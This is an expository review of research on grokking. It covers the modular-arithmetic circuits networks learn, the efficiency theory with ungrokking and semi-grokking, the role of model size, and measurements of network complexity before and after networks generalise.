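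Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, used a similar task to find out which neurons determine the network's answers before and after the change. Each input was a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the values at three fixed positions. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons on 1,000 strings. Storing the answers as a list takes 1,000 bits, while the rule only has to specify three positions out of 40, which takes about 13 bits.

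They then removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest group that gave the same predictions as the full network. This group was large while the network was memorising, but when the network generalised it shrank to six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Three binary values have eight combinations, so the networks with eight neurons may have used one for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also describe a way to solve the task with six.

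The neurons in the final group were largely inactive during memorisation. Their weights began to grow rapidly slightly before test accuracy jumped, while the other neurons' weights slowly shrank. This differs somewhat from the modular addition network, where the circuit had been forming for thousands of steps before the jump. Both networks, however, contained the generalising and memorising parts at the same time, and the jump came when the balance between them changed.

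Here too, training did not produce the shortest solution. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that four neurons are enough for the task, but none of the five networks learned that arrangement.

The memorising solution may also contain a little of the rule. When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on the tables from the 2022 experiments, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero for division but well above chance for addition. The accuracy for addition matched the share of test cells that have the same two numbers as a training cell in reverse order. The same was true of Manir and Rupa's two-layer network, which ignores the order of the numbers by design. The transformers had apparently learned to ignore the order long before they learned to add.

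### How the neurons multiply

Researchers have since revised the account of the algorithm, mostly its middle step. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, which a single neuron cannot do directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present in the neurons' output and that parts of the attention mechanism, which combines information from the two inputs, could supply some of them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this work did not explain how the layer of neurons produces its output.

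Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a method that needs no multiplication. They called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza, because it uses points inside the circle as well as on its edge. The network averages the two input points to find their midpoint, and the line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint determines the answer.

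This method works poorly for numbers opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have the same midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero for opposite points. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues trained a network on a 59-number clock, and it got 32.8 percent of pairs right when they left it only one circle and 91.4 percent when they left it three.

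The neurons can find the direction of the midpoint with a simple operation. Suppose a neuron adds a wave from each input, both shifted by the same angle φ:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The sum w(a + b) now appears, but halved. Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, so squaring the neuron's input produces a wave in w(a + b), shifted by 2φ. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues found this doubled shift in the outgoing weights of their trained neurons. Those neurons cut off negative values instead of squaring, but the researchers showed that this works in much the same way. Each neuron also produces unwanted waves that depend on its own φ. These cancel when the network adds up many neurons with different shifts, leaving the highest peak at the right answer.

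The Clock and the Pizza now seem less different than their names suggest. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks and one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In that network too, the first layer of neurons worked with the sum of two points on a circle, as in the Pizza. They conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

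*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are easy to confuse. The Clock formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the output of an artificial Pizza network, and vice versa. A better test is whether the score a network gives the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 1 means no dependence, Zhong and colleagues' Clock network was at 0.85 and their Pizza network at 0.17. The 2026 paper's new networks were between 0.976 and 0.990, much closer to the Clock network. This need not contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who also found that distance hardly matters in networks that, like these, have separate weights for the two inputs.

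These revisions don't change the central finding that networks represent the numbers as waves. Similar waves have turned up in other kinds of model. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a neuron in a transformer trained on a more complicated arithmetic task closely matches the theoretical wave pattern. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products of sines and cosines in a model that produces its answers as images.

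Newer results have changed the claim that a handful of frequencies is enough for every network. In a study by He and colleagues, a network with 512 neurons trained on a 23-number clock used all 11 available frequencies. Each neuron settled on one, usually the frequency that was strong and well aligned in its random starting weights. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a single layer of neurons and no trainable encoding of the numbers use about n/2 frequencies on a clock of n numbers. They also found that adding a trainable encoding or another layer reduces this to a few, but they don't know why. The compactness of the rule therefore depends partly on the network's design.

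In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, but in He and colleagues' network, the norm of the weights was still growing when test loss dropped sharply. Weight decay was already removing the surplus frequencies from each neuron, but the dominant frequency was growing faster than the others shrank. Weight decay became the stronger force only after about step 10,000, and test accuracy then rose slowly towards 100 percent. A network's neurons can thus lose their surplus frequencies while its weights as a whole get larger.

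## Why training replaces the memorising solution

A network that has memorised its training data already gets every training answer right, so it is not obvious why further training should change how it works. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the rule produces the same training answers with smaller weights than memorisation does, and that weight decay gradually moves the network towards the rule.

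### Efficiency

A network answers correctly if the right answer has the highest score, but the loss keeps falling as its lead over the other scores grows, because the network gives the right answer a probability closer to 1. Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by the same number above 1 therefore lowers the loss. Larger scores usually need larger weights, and weight decay shrinks weights, so training settles where the growth from lowering the loss balances the shrinkage from weight decay.

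Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small parameter norm. Their theory has three ingredients:

1. Two circuits can fit the training data, but only one of them works on new inputs.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The memorising circuit appears first because the network learns it faster. As the generalising circuit develops, it can produce part of the score with a smaller weight norm than the memorising circuit needs, so the network can reduce its total loss by relying on it more.

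Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 1 to give right answers a score of 1, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2. Suppose also that each circuit's norm grows in proportion to its score, that the circuits use separate weights, and that the scores on the training data add up to 10. Weight decay acts on the sum of the squared weights:

| Score from generalising circuit | Score from memorising circuit | Sum of squared weights |
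|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 + 400 = 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 + 256 = 260 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 + 100 = 125 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 + 16 = 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

The network answers the training examples equally well in every row, so only weight decay favours one row over another, and it pushes the network towards the fourth. Some memorisation survives there because the weight penalty rises with the square of the score a circuit produces, so even an inefficient circuit adds little penalty for its first few points.

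The table also shows the sudden jump in test accuracy. On a new input, the memorising circuit's score goes to a wrong answer, so the network answers incorrectly in the first two rows and correctly in the last two. The switch happens when the scores are equal.

In a network with several layers, scores grow faster than the weight norm. For example, doubling every weight in a simple two-layer network doubles the norm but quadruples the scores. Varma and colleagues prove that in such cases the sum of the training loss and the weight penalty can be lowest when the network uses only the more efficient circuit. We can't tell from the theory alone whether a real network will end up with a mixture.

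Varma and colleagues tested the three ingredients in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. The generalising table started to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising one. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but the researchers built them in and do not explain why real networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorise the training examples.

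### The critical dataset size

The theory must also explain why the generalising circuit should be more efficient. Suppose we add one example to the training data of a network trained with weight decay. The network needs to change only if it answers the new example incorrectly, and correcting the answer then requires a larger weight norm. A memorising circuit needs this increase for nearly every new example, while a generalising circuit doesn't because it already answers new examples correctly.

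Memorising should therefore be more efficient than learning the rule for a very small dataset and less efficient for a large one. Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical dataset size. In the example, suppose the memorising circuit's squared norm for a score of 1 is the number of training examples divided by 1,000. At 4,000 examples it is 4, as in the table. At 1,000 examples the two circuits are equally efficient. At 250, memorising is more efficient and the best split is reversed, with a score of 8 from memory and 2 from the rule.

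The strength of weight decay does not affect this crossover, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay may speed up grokking but will not change the critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to test how the weight norm each solution needs depends on the amount of training data. They trained some one-layer transformers on random answers, so they could only memorise, and others on enough correct answers that the general rule accounted for over 95 percent of the size of their output scores. With more data, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while the generalising networks did not. Individual networks varied a lot, however, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

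### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the theory is right, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when trained further on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smaller subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, although the networks still got every pair in the subset right. The subset size at which this happened was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. They also found ungrokking on other arithmetic tasks, and for most of these the strength of weight decay again made little difference.

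Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory because it shows that training can favour either solution, depending on how much there is to memorise. These networks already had a rule that answered all their remaining training pairs correctly, and no new data contradicted it. If grokking were only a slow search for the rule, further training would not be expected to return them to memorising after they had found it.

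Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture that gets only some new inputs right. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly showed it at the end of training. One network had reached 83 percent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. A network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55 percent after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100 percent, possibly because it had found a more efficient version of the rule.

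Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allowed it without requiring it. The results also suggest there is no single critical dataset size. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70 percent test accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

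### Later tests

Later experiments have found similar thresholds, but a network that fails to generalise may just need more time. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks learning modular addition memorised without generalising when they had too little data. As the dataset grew past the threshold, the number of steps needed to generalise fell from 3,500 to 500. At 500 steps, the networks had only just memorised the training data.

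In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the threshold at about 25 percent of the table. On a clock with 107 numbers, their networks did not generalise when trained on 20 percent of the table (about 2,300 pairs) for 30,000 steps. But many of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained for millions of steps generalised from fewer than 2,100 pairs. Singh and colleagues may therefore have found a higher threshold partly because they trained for fewer steps.

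Singh and colleagues then trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition on a 113-number clock. These networks generalised from 20 percent of the table, even without weight decay, and their norms increased. Singh and colleagues conclude that a shrinking norm is not essential to grokking. The experiment does not directly test the critical size for ordinary training, because the output probabilities give a network more information than the correct answers alone.

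Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tested 384 combinations of settings on networks with two hidden layers. Kataria tracked the norm in 14 runs with a clear delay, and in all of them it was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The median ratio of the norm at generalisation to the norm at memorisation was 0.42. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the shrinking caused the networks to generalise.

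The same experiments seem to challenge the prediction about weight decay. Nearly all runs generalised within 150,000 steps when weight decay was 1.0 or higher, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. Kataria suggests that the memorising solution is stable under weak weight decay. But in Kataria's fitted formula, generalising takes about 4.4 times as long when weight decay is ten times lower, so some of the failed runs may have ended too early. The ungrokking experiments avoid part of this problem because they start from networks that already generalise.

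*Grokking Can Be Steered* provides another test by comparing standard training with other rules for updating the weights. Some of these rules keep adding weight that has no effect on the training answers, which works against weight decay. Networks trained this way fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through that data. A rule designed to keep pushing the weights in a single direction that didn't affect the training answers also prevented grokking. Grokking still occurred when the direction kept changing or the push faded away. These results support the idea that weight decay has to remove leftover weights before the network can generalise.

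### Norm and bits

Efficiency in this theory refers to norm, so the theory supports the claim about compactness only if the circuit with the smaller norm also takes fewer bits to specify. Varma and colleagues did not measure whether it does. As the dataset grows, both the norm and the number of bits should rise for memorised answers and stay level for the rule.

But the crossovers for norm and for bits could be at different dataset sizes. At 1,000 pairs, roughly where the ungrokking networks were balanced between the two circuits, a table of the answers takes about 6,800 bits. If norm matched bits exactly, the rule inside the network would also take about 6,800 bits. But the rule could take many more bits and still have the smaller norm, because a small weight can require great precision.

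The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) asks whether a smaller norm helps the network find the rule, or whether finding the rule allows the norm to shrink without harming accuracy. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm fixed at various levels and found that networks still grokked, but that the delay grew exponentially with the norm. Networks can also grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues describe as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that training itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

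### How model size changes the competition

The efficiency of the two circuits also depends on the size of the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the width of one-layer transformers learning addition with 113 numbers. The wider networks could memorise more random answers but needed less data to learn the rule. A network of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from about 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000.

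Huang and colleagues combined the two trends to predict how a network will behave. If it has the capacity to memorise all the training answers, it keeps relying on memorisation when the dataset is below the critical size, semi-groks near that size and groks above it. If it lacks that capacity, it memorises some of the answers and may then learn part of the rule to fit the rest, a pattern they call progression. The weight norm typically rises during progression, whereas it falls during grokking, so limited capacity and a preference for small weights are different reasons for learning a rule.

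For certain amounts of data, the map predicts that test accuracy will rise, fall and rise again as networks get larger, a pattern known as double descent. With 2,600 training pairs, very small networks learned part of the rule, networks with widths of 24 to 40 only memorised, and larger ones began to generalise again. The middle-sized networks had just enough capacity to store the answers, but there was too little data for the rule to be more efficient than memorising.

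### The time to memorise and the time to generalise

The map leaves out networks that have room to memorise everything but generalise without first doing so. Song and Ye (2026) found many such networks in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained two-layer transformers of different sizes on half of a division table. They used clocks with a prime number of positions so that every division by a number other than zero has exactly one answer. They explain their results by comparing two times.

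The memorisation time is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, that a network needs to reach 99 percent training accuracy on random data containing as many bits as the division answers. The network can only memorise random data, because there is no pattern to learn. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until the network gets 99 percent of the unseen divisions right. This measure is less clean because the network may also be memorising during that time.

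As the networks get larger, they go through three regimes:

- The smallest networks fit neither the training data nor the test data.
- Medium-sized networks can learn the rule sooner than they could memorise the answers, and at least some runs generalise without a delay.
- Larger networks memorise so quickly that they fit the training data before they generalise.

Song and Ye found that the memorisation time depends mainly on f, the number of bits in the data divided by the network's estimated capacity, which they put at about 0.785 bits per weight by training on random data. Their fitted formula is

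memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f).

A dataset that would fill half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise. In a network with ten times as many weights, the same dataset would fill 5 percent and take about 21 epochs, roughly 150 times fewer. The generalisation time also falls with size, but in the fit a tenfold increase makes it only about 13 times shorter. Large networks tend to memorise first because size speeds up memorising more than it speeds up learning the rule.

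Song and Ye compared the size at which the two times cross with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay. Across ten clocks of 97 to 139 numbers, the two sizes rose together almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But the delays began at sizes about 32 percent below the crossing, so the crossing needs a correction before it can predict the exact size. The comparison is also not fully independent, because the generalisation time and the delay both come from the same record of test accuracy.

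Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, even one epoch. Near the size where delays became consistent, the shortest delay in ten runs was often only one to five epochs, compared with hundreds of thousands of steps in the best-known run of 2022. The results therefore show which solution a network reaches first, but they may not explain why some networks take so long to replace a memorising solution.

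### A clock too large for consistent delays

A larger clock has a larger table, so a network needs more weights to memorise it quickly, but those extra weights also help the network learn the rule sooner. Song and Ye made separate fits to the data from the ten clocks, including a steeper formula for memorisation time. From these they calculated that the range of network sizes at which memorising is faster should shrink as the clock grows, and disappear at about 168 numbers, with a 95 percent interval from 149 to 193. They predicted that no network of any size would show a delay in every run on clocks larger than that.

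The prediction was roughly right. None of the sizes they tested on clocks with 193, 197 or 199 numbers had a delay in all ten runs, although five sizes did on clocks with 173, 181 and 191. When they reduced the training data for the 197-number clock from 50 percent of the table to 40 percent or less, consistent delays returned at some sizes. This fits their explanation, since a smaller dataset is quicker to memorise.

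The calculation fits less well. Song and Ye measured the two times directly on larger clocks, and the curves crossed on all six clocks they tested with 173 to 197 numbers, where their formulas predict no crossing. The result also depends on requiring a delay in all ten runs. At one network size on the 197-number clock, eight of the ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs. The limit near 168 is therefore an estimate of where consistent delays become rare, and some delayed generalisation still occurs above it.

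### Room to memorise

These experiments are some evidence against a common explanation of generalisation, in which a network memorises until it runs out of space and then has to learn a rule. On the clock with 149 numbers, half the division table contains about 79,800 bits by Song and Ye's measure, so a network needs about 102,000 weights to memorise it. With about 324,000 weights, more than three times as many, four of the ten runs still reached high test accuracy no later than high training accuracy. The smallest network in which all ten runs showed a delay had about 436,000 weights.

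Like the 2022 networks, those four had enough space to memorise and still learned the rule, but they learned it before they had finished memorising. In Song and Ye's account, a network with enough space may learn the rule first simply because memorising would take longer. This is compatible with the efficiency theory, since the simulation by Varma and colleagues also had no delay when the two circuits could grow equally fast.

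The way Song and Ye measured accuracy may exaggerate how often networks generalise immediately. They used dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, and left it on when measuring training accuracy but not test accuracy. On random data, measuring training accuracy without dropout after each epoch made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some runs that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have fitted their training data slightly before they generalised.

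The smallest networks that got nearly all the training and test answers right often had slightly too few weights to memorise the training data, by Song and Ye's estimate of capacity. This suggests that the rule fits into a network that could not store the answers as random data, although the difference in size was small. The result is therefore evidence about the number of bits the solution needs as well as the norm of its weights.

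Limited capacity can also make a rule harder to learn. Huang and colleagues added between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers to a training set of 3,000 additions. The networks failed to generalise on addition until they were about 1,570 times larger than those that learned only addition. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network needs spare capacity for the rule after storing the random answers. But capacity alone does not seem to explain the result, because doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the size at which the networks began to generalise.

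## Measured complexity before, during and after grokking

The efficiency theory concerns the norm of the weights, which can shrink without the network becoming any easier to describe. Several groups have therefore tracked other measures of complexity during training, and mostly found that a network becomes more compact when it generalises. But in experiments on trained networks that had all learned the same rule, some were far more compact than others.

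### Compressing a network at each stage

DeMoss and colleagues saved copies of their networks during training and turned each copy into the smallest file they could. Compressing the raw weights achieves little, because they start at random values and training adds more randomness. Most of this detail has no effect on the network's answers, however. In a plain-language account of the work, DeMoss and colleagues compare their method to JPEG, which shrinks image files by dropping detail that people do not notice. They use the training loss to decide how much detail can go:

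1. They split each weight matrix into independent patterns and keep only the strongest. If four patterns have strengths of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, a threshold of 90 percent keeps the first two.
2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a chosen step. With a step of 0.1, a value of 0.234 becomes 0.2.
3. They run the simplified network on the training data and reject it if its loss differs from the original's by more than the tolerance.
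4. They compress the accepted weights with bzip2, a standard program for compressing files, and record the size of the result.

A search program repeats this process with different thresholds and rounding steps and keeps the smallest file. Storing a 128 by 512 matrix as patterns saves space only if 102 or fewer patterns remain, so matrices that need more stay in their original form.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with 113 numbers, using 20 or 30 percent of each table as training data. They repeated the main experiments from six random starting points. On all four tasks, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training answers and fell as they generalised. Networks with no weight decay or other restriction on their weights also became complex as they memorised, but stayed complex and never generalised.

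An untrained network again counts as simple, despite its random weights, so the rise in measured complexity reflects information required to get the training answers right.

The main experiments allowed simplification to change the loss by up to 1, which is generous. A network that gives every right answer a probability close to 100 percent could drop to 37 percent after simplification and stay within that limit. Measured complexity also rose and fell at the other tolerances the researchers tried.

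A measurement may show no fall in complexity because the compression method is too crude to detect it. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights, file size barely changed throughout training. Their full procedure compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than such naive methods. Rounding without removing patterns produced files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and it did not reveal the fall for addition and subtraction in networks that had only weight decay.

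Even the smallest compressed files are large compared with the task. Based on the dimensions in the paper, a one-layer network has a little over 200,000 weights, or about 7 million bits at 32 bits each. Compressing it by a factor of 35 would leave roughly 200,000 bits, more than ten times the size of a plain table of the training answers. The measurements show the network becoming more compact than it was while memorising, but not more compact than that table.

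### A penalty on rank and precision

DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks behind the main result with weight decay and two additions, which were meant to limit the rank and precision that weight decay leaves unrestricted. The first was a penalty on spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of a matrix's effective rank. Because of the logarithm, reducing the effective rank from 100 to 50 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 10 to 5. The second was fresh random noise, added to every weight at each step so that a network could not rely on any detail finer than the noise.

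This combination produced grokking on all four tasks, and the trained networks had lower effective rank and smaller files than networks trained with weight decay alone.

It also makes the main result harder to interpret. The training procedure rewards low rank and coarse weights, and both lower the measured complexity, so complexity might have fallen even if the networks had learned no rule. But the penalty applied from the first step, and complexity still rose until the networks had memorised their answers. The unrestricted networks cannot show whether the penalty or the rule caused the later fall, because they had neither. A better control is a network trained under the same restrictions on data with no rule to learn.

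### Training on random answers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran such a control in *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on half of the table for each of the four operations with 97 numbers. The transformer had about 150 million weights, based on the dimensions they list, which is far more than networks in this field usually have.

Their complexity measure is lower when the weights contain repeated or regular patterns. They replaced each weight with a number from 0 to 3, depending on which quarter of its matrix's values it fell into, so shrinking all the weights in a matrix by the same factor doesn't affect the result. They then cut each matrix into blocks of four by four numbers. For each distinct block, they estimated the length of the shortest program that prints it, using a catalogue of the outputs of enormous numbers of tiny programs, and added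 the base-2 logarithm of the number of copies. A block that takes 20 bits and occurs 1,024 times adds 30 bits to the total instead of 20,480. The total leaves out the bits needed to record where each copy goes, so it indicates how regular the weights are but is not the length of a full description of them.

This index was high while the network memorised, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as test accuracy rose, and was lowest at the end of training. It changed in the same way in a two-layer transformer. When the researchers trained a network on random answers, the index stayed high. When they shuffled the weights of a network that had generalised, the index rose back to nearly its starting level, which means that the arrangement of the weights, not only their values, had become simpler.

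The file sizes measured by DeMoss and colleagues start low and rise during memorisation, but the index does not. It has no loss tolerance, so it counts the random starting weights as complex even though the network doesn't need them. Part of its fall may therefore come from the removal of this starting noise. The random-answer control suggests that fitting the data is not enough to remove the noise.

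*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) separates the two effects more directly by tracking effective rank. In its transformer, weight decay alone lowered the effective rank of the weights leading into the neurons to about 60 percent of its starting value, whether or not the network grokked. A second, sharp drop came as the network shifted to generalising. In plainer networks, effective rank fell by 10.5 percent in runs that grokked and by 1.1 percent in runs that fitted random answers. Before a run began to generalise, its weights used as many directions as those of a run that never grokked, measured at the same training step. Afterwards they used far fewer.

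These controls make it unlikely that the fall is just a side effect of long training with weight decay, but they do not show that the fall causes the network to generalise. Zhang and colleagues report that the layers whose complexity fell most also mattered most for the answers. They call this link causal, but it is a correlation across layers and doesn't show what would happen to test accuracy if someone prevented a layer from becoming simpler.

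Zhang and colleagues explain the fall with a simplified model that they designed for the purpose. It represents the task as a 97-by-97 grid of frequency pairs. A memorising solution spreads over all 9,409 cells, while addition needs only the 97 on the diagonal. The model moves from the first to the second because they built in a penalty on the number of cells in use and a step that deletes weak ones. They state that the sudden change is a property of this design and that they did not derive it from how transformers train. They add that the grid is accurate mainly for addition and subtraction, and that they have not made a full comparison across training procedures and network sizes.

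The deep network also showed a more concrete sign of simplification. After it had generalised, bypassing the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy. In another test, about 40 of the 48 layers were nearly inactive. The network came to use only a small part of its depth, although the task did not require it to stop using the rest.

### Complexity during the plateau

If greater compactness makes a network generalise, complexity should start falling before test accuracy rises. It does by some measures but not by others.

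In *Grokking as Compression*, another version of *Grokking as Simplification*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measured how many different linear calculations a network uses and found that the number fell steadily during the plateau. In a linear calculation, moving the input along a straight line also moves the output along a straight line. A network can approximate a complicated function by using different linear calculations for different inputs.

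To count the linear calculations a network uses, Liu and colleagues took two inputs, moved from one to the other in 20 equal steps, and scored how close the outputs came to a straight line. A score of 1 means that a single linear calculation can serve both inputs. They did this for every pair and entered the scores in a matrix. They then used the spread of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise its structure, to estimate how many groups the inputs fall into, and called this estimate the linear mapping number.

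For example, suppose six inputs form three pairs, with scores of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The matrix has three eigenvalues of 2 and three of 0. Dividing them by their total gives three nonzero shares of one third. The entropy of these shares is log2(3) bits, and raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives 3. The result would be 1 if all six inputs shared one calculation and 6 if no two inputs shared a calculation.

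Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 80 percent of the possible inputs for each of three tasks: addition with 31 numbers, combining reorderings of four objects, and comparing two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, with an output of 1 wherever the digits differ. In all three, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. Over that period, its relation to the test loss was nearly a straight line, while the parameter norm's was strongly curved. In the addition run, the network had memorised its answers by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600, and the linear mapping number fell for most of the long plateau in between.

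In the binary task, the number rose again after the network had generalised and then fell a second time, with turning points at 20 and 15. Each of the five digits has four possible input pairs, which makes 20 in total, or 15 if the network treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that the network moved between these two ways of handling the pairs, but they left its internal workings for later study. If they are right, the number rose because the network switched from one generalising solution to another that was slightly less compact.

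A practical weakness of the measure is that only the first hidden layer showed the gradual fall. In the addition network, the numbers for the encoding layer and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation, so an investigator has to know which layer to measure. The measure is also hard to take literally as an amount of information. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of mappings by the size of one mapping, but a single mapping from the network's 100 hidden neurons to its 31 outputs has 3,100 weights. At two bits each, those weights take 6,200 bits, which is already more than the 3,800 bits needed for a table of the training answers.

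Other measures give mixed evidence about the timing. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many separate features a network's neurons represented as it learned addition with 53 numbers. The count dropped sharply just as the network generalised, whereas the LLC declined more smoothly through training, although the two were closely correlated (0.908). Bereska and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. *Less is More* (2025) measured the number of directions in which a transformer's internal representations vary locally. In the runs that grokked, this number rose in the first few thousand steps and then fell. In two runs with too little data to generalise, it rose and then stayed mostly flat.

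Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the LLC in networks whose neurons square their inputs. Averaged over 100 runs, it rose to a peak during the plateau, then fell as test accuracy climbed, even though they estimated it from training data alone. It kept falling after accuracy levelled off.

The evidence for this decline comes from measurement, because their theory does not by itself predict it. For the network they tracked, with 53 numbers and 1,024 neurons, their formulas give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for memorisation and about 81,000 for the generalising solution. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer of weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower final value if some neurons are redundant, but about two-thirds of them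 would have to be redundant for the LLC to drop below 27,000.

Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising circuit grows while the memorised answers are still in place. A measure of the whole network counts both, so it may not fall until the memorised part disappears. This may be why some measures change only at the jump in test accuracy. The linear mapping number reflects how the network treats its inputs, and it may respond earlier, as the circuit grows. If so, the different timings are compatible, but when a measure falls at the same time as the jump, the timing doesn't show which caused the other.

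### Grokked and steadily trained networks

The experiments so far compare a network with an earlier version of itself or with one that failed to generalise. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues compared networks that grokked with networks that learned the same task in the ordinary way. They kept the data, the design and the weight decay the same and changed only the scale of the starting weights, since larger starting weights produce a longer delay before generalising. They classed a run as grokking if the network took longer to generalise after fitting the training data than it had taken to fit that data, and as steady learning otherwise.

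One task was addition with 113 numbers, in which a network with a single layer of 512 neurons trained on 70 percent of the pairs. The other used the Ising model from physics, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. Below a critical temperature the spins tend to line up, and above it they are disordered. The network had to classify snapshots of a 16 by 16 grid as ordered or disordered after training on 300 of them.

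Both kinds of training led to the same features. In the addition networks, each neuron responded mainly to one frequency. A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of a single frequency equally would score 0.5 on the measure used; the grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the steadily trained ones 0.53. In the Ising networks, the neurons in the final layer mostly tracked the energy of the snapshot, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. They tracked it less closely after grokking, and in three of the grokked runs some neurons tracked the overall balance of up and down spins instead.

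The researchers then measured how well each network survived pruning. They removed a growing fraction of the smallest weights in every layer and recorded the test accuracy each time. If a is the average accuracy over all fractions from 0 to 1, the compressibility score is

c = 1 / (1 − a).

A network that keeps perfect accuracy until half its weights are removed and then fails completely has an average of 0.5 and a score of 2. If it fails at 80 percent instead, its score is 5. The score roughly estimates how many times smaller the network could be.

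On the addition task, all the grokked networks had about the same score, whatever the scale of their starting weights. Among the steadily trained networks, smaller starting weights gave higher scores. Manning-Coe and colleagues call this the compressive regime. But as the score rose, the training loss increased linearly and the neurons became less specialised in single frequencies.

The largest gain came from a separate set of runs with ten times as much weight decay. In the best of these, the researchers could remove 95 percent of the weights with a 5 percent drop in accuracy, and they reported 25-fold compression relative to the full network. Their abstract describes this as five times the compression that grokking achieved, but the body of the paper compares it with the best result at the original weight decay. The factor of five therefore does not isolate the effect of grokking.

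These extreme networks also weaken the comparison because their neurons had almost entirely stopped specialising in single frequencies. The finding that both kinds of training produce the same features therefore does not extend to them. They were also close to failing, as networks with 30 percent more weight decay did not learn at all.

Ordinary training produced the compressive regime only under some settings. The regime disappeared when the researchers used 200 examples per training step instead of 64, and it never appeared on the Ising task. Grokked networks were therefore less compressible than some steadily trained ones under particular settings, and about as compressible as the others. This rules out the idea that grokking is an especially good way to obtain a compact network.

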